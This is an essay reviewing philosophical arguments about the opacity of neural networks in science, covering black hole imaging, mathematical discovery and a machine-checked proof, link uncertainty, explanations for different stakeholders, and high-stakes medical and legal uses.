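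Suppose a picture has two pixels, and the only measurement is that their brightnesses add up to 10. Then 10 and 0, 7 and 3, and 5 and 5 all fit. A program designed to produce smooth pictures will output 5 and 5, which may be wrong. Astronomers therefore use several programs with different assumptions and trust only the features that appear consistently. The bright ring around each black hole did, but the positions of the brightest spots on the ring didn't.

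This work is slow. The collaboration published its first picture of M87*, the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, in 2019 from observations made in 2017, and published a picture from the 2018 observations only in 2024. Neural networks could speed it up, although the collaboration hadn't yet used machine learning in its official imaging papers when Doboszewski and Elder wrote. They examine three proposals for using neural networks.

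R2D2, which researchers developed for a different set of radio telescopes, uses a series of networks that improve a picture in turn:

new picture = old picture + network(old picture, remaining error)

The remaining error is the part of the data that the previous picture doesn't explain. Astronomers can look at the picture after each round and see fine details appear after the broad shapes, but they can't say why a network made a particular correction.

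α-DPI estimates features such as the diameter and brightness of the ring. A network proposes many combinations of values, and a second step gives more weight to those that fit the telescope data. This step can discard bad proposals, but it can't find good values that the network never proposed.

PRIMO used the same 2017 data to produce a picture of M87* twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO uses machine learning but no neural network. It extracts recurring patterns from 30,720 simulated pictures of black holes, then looks for the mixture of patterns that best fits the data. People can follow this method fairly well, but not the simulations that supply the pictures.

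The simulations calculate how hot, magnetised gas moves around a black hole. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, astronomers compared them with 11 findings from observations, and no simulation matched all 11. Six seemed to at first, but each failed to match at least one finding when researchers ran it for longer. The astronomers don't know whether the simulations leave out some physics, one of the findings is wrong, or the calculations are too coarse. Doboszewski and Elder consider this the most troubling opacity they found, and it doesn't come from neural networks. A network trained on the simulations could still reproduce their errors.

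### Trusting a picture without understanding the network

Doboszewski and Elder propose conditions for trusting an opaque method. Its training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers should keep track of any bias their choices introduce. They should also test the method on objects that astronomers have already studied in other ways. If they want to go beyond what those tests cover, for example by producing sharper pictures, the results should agree with those of independent methods.

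An example from cosmology shows why the training data matter. Researchers trained a network on simulated universes to estimate a universe's density of matter from a single galaxy. It was accurate to within about 10%, but it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. The failure was hard to explain because nobody knew what the network had learned.

A network's answers are easiest to check when people can inspect them directly. In a search for asteroid trails in the Hubble telescope's archive, volunteers found 1,488 trails, and a network trained on their answers flagged 2,487 more possible trails. Astronomers inspected each of these and confirmed 1,701, or 68%, without needing to know how the network recognised a trail. But they couldn't learn from this inspection how many trails the network had missed.

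Nobody can check a picture of a black hole by looking at the black hole directly, so researchers have to check whether different methods produce the same picture. This works only if the methods are independent. Suppose two methods each add the same false bright spot to 10% of pictures. Both will add it to the same picture 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if both errors come from one faulty simulation. In the second case, the methods' agreement adds no evidence that the spot is real beyond what one method provides.

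This is a difficulty for PRIMO, which relies on an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from an earlier image made with the same data. In one reassuring test, the method still worked after training on random blobs instead of simulated black holes, though it needed more patterns. But Doboszewski and Elder advise against drawing conclusions from details finer than the telescopes can resolve, because no other method can confirm those details.

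Their argument is convincing for repeated observations of a familiar object, where older programs could do the same job more slowly. But it doesn't make the networks less opaque. An astronomer who sees another program brighten the same side of the ring still doesn't learn why R2D2 did.

### Discovering a claim and justifying it

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opacity matters mainly when a network's output is itself the claim that needs support. If the output only suggests where to look, scientists can justify what they find there in the usual way.

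One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its signature, a whole number that describes the knot algebraically. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a connection seemed likely. The gradients of the loss indicated that three measurements mattered most, and the mathematicians used these to formulate a conjecture. They then found counterexamples, revised the conjecture and proved it.

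Srinivas and Fleuret showed that gradients can mislead, but the proof doesn't depend on the network, so a misleading gradient would only have wasted the mathematicians' time.

Duede's other example is predicting where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. A method's score is how often it ranks a place that had an aftershock above one that didn't. The existing theory scored 0.583 and a network scored 0.85, which suggested a better theory was possible. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists hadn't thought these quantities were relevant. A theory that includes them still has to fit the evidence about earthquakes, whether or not the network represents them internally.

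A picture of a black hole is different because it is the finding itself. Duede thinks scientists usually can't justify a finding of this kind without understanding the network, since past accuracy alone falls short of the standards of most sciences. This is too strict, because astronomers can also use independent methods, which support the picture directly if they produce the same ring.

Proof checkers provide even stronger support. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, imagine a network that predicts whether four colours are enough to colour a map without giving neighbouring regions the same colour. Even if the network had never made a mistake, its answer for a new map would be only good evidence, because nobody would know how the network had reached it. If a network writes out a full proof instead, a conventional program can check every step.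 People understand how the checker works, so they can know the theorem is true even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written Lean's checker in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to affect the others. The checker doesn't verify that the code states the right problem, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that experts still had to confirm that it did. Techno-Science's *An AI solves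 the Riemann hypothesis* reports that they confirmed it the next day. The proof's validity therefore doesn't depend on what happened inside Claude. But Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments in the proof, so mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true without fully knowing why.

### The link between model and world

Scientists often want to understand something in the world, and a correct answer may not be enough for that. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, rather than the model's complexity.

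A model can have this problem even when everyone understands it. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two kinds of people live on a grid and move whenever fewer than 30% of their neighbours are like them. The grid ends up segregated, which shows how segregation could arise. But researchers couldn't use the model to explain real cities until they had evidence that such preferences affect where people move.

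Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she regards as equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records, but doctors know less about how the patterns in those records relate to disease.

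The remaining network predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures of each person, it correctly identified which of two men was gay 91% of the time and which of two women was gay 83% of the time. Its developers saw this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

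These examples show that outside evidence matters, but they don't show that opacity is unimportant. Sullivan didn't measure how well anyone understood the three networks, which also differ in their data and tasks. Medical knowledge about moles supports the mole network only if the network is responding to the mole. Ratti (2026) points out in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that a network may detect cancer in medical images by using non-medical information accidentally left in them. Such shortcuts are hard to anticipate when people can't tell what a network uses.

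Deep Patient may have had a milder form of this problem. It was unexpectedly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. The developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests was a poor guide to who would become ill. If so, the network was relying partly on doctors' decisions to order tests instead of on signs of disease.

Sullivan accepts that researchers must know something about the network to rule out such proxies, and thinks saliency maps and similar tests can tell them enough. This is optimistic, because Shah and colleagues found maps that highlighted parts of an image the network didn't use. So opacity contributes to link uncertainty, because it's harder to show how a network relates to the phenomenon it models when nobody understands the network.

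### Who needs which explanation

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) starts from Humphreys's idea that opacity is relative to a person. Zednik asks what different people need to know about the same system, using the example of a program that estimates the risk of lending to someone.

| Person | What they need to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bank clerk | What to enter and what comes out | The format for a date of birth |
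| Employee who decides on the loan | What the output means | Whether 0.794 is a high risk |
| Applicant | Which facts affected the decision | Whether a low income led to the refusal |
| Regulator | Whether the program breaks any rules | Whether a foreign birthplace raises the risk score |
| Developer | How the program turns inputs into outputs | Which internal variables to change |

Zednik argues that most of these people need an explanation that refers to the world outside the program. An applicant, for instance, wants to hear about income and would learn nothing from a list of weights.

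But someone may have to study the network before anyone can give the applicant this explanation. Zednik retells a story, probably untrue, about a network that seemed to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones but was actually telling sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs of friendly tanks all showed good weather. An officer needs to know only that the network relies on the weather, but to discover this, someone would have to examine the network or test it on friendly tanks under a cloudy sky.

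Zednik's account also makes it easier to see what changes when a network is put to a new use. Suppose a bank uses a network to decide which customers get a brochure, then starts using the same network to refuse loans. The weights are the same, and the engineers know as much about them as before. The network was just as hard to explain when it was choosing who got a brochure, but nobody minded then. Now customers ask why the bank refused them a loan, and nobody can tell them.

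The new use therefore made it important to answer a question that the bank had never needed to answer, but it didn't cause the difficulty of answering it. A use can also add to opacity indirectly, for instance if a company restricts access to a network because it has become valuable, but then the cause is the secrecy.

### One patient or one defendant

The argument for trusting opaque networks is weakest where nobody can check an output independently before acting on it. A doctor can order a biopsy of a mole that a network classifies as cancerous, but may not order one if the network classifies it as healthy, so a cancer could go unnoticed for a long time. If a judge imprisons a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody finds out, even later, whether that person would have committed another crime if released.

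One answer is that a good record is enough. Doboszewski and Elder draw on Durán and Jongsma, who argue that people may believe a system's results if it produces trustworthy ones most of the time. But a good record may not apply to new conditions. Sullivan notes that developers trained the mole network mainly on white skin, and that it is unreliable on other skin tones.

Suppose a network is right for 97% of patients with light skin and 77% of patients with dark skin. If 90% of the patients in a test have light skin, its overall accuracy is 95%. A doctor who knows only this figure will trust the network too much when a patient has dark skin.

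Testing each group separately would reveal the gap without anyone looking inside the network. But people can test only for differences they have thought of, and a hospital may later buy a new camera or start treating different patients. Knowing how a network works can help people predict where it will fail. Gao and colleagues, for example, knew how their model counted brackets, so they predicted that it would make mistakes on long lists.

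Even a record that does carry over leaves some questions open. A defendant may want to know whether a score depended on race or on a typing error, and neither can be determined from the score's average accuracy. Doboszewski and Elder agree that people may have a right to such explanations. They consider astronomy an easier case partly because an incorrect image of a black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone. Duede also counts medical diagnosis among the uses in which opacity matters.

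A doctor could still be right to use a network that nobody understands. If it has made fewer mistakes than doctors on similar patients, refusing to use it could lead to avoidable deaths. But the doctor would be accepting the risk that it fails in ways nobody can foresee, and understanding the network better could reduce that risk.
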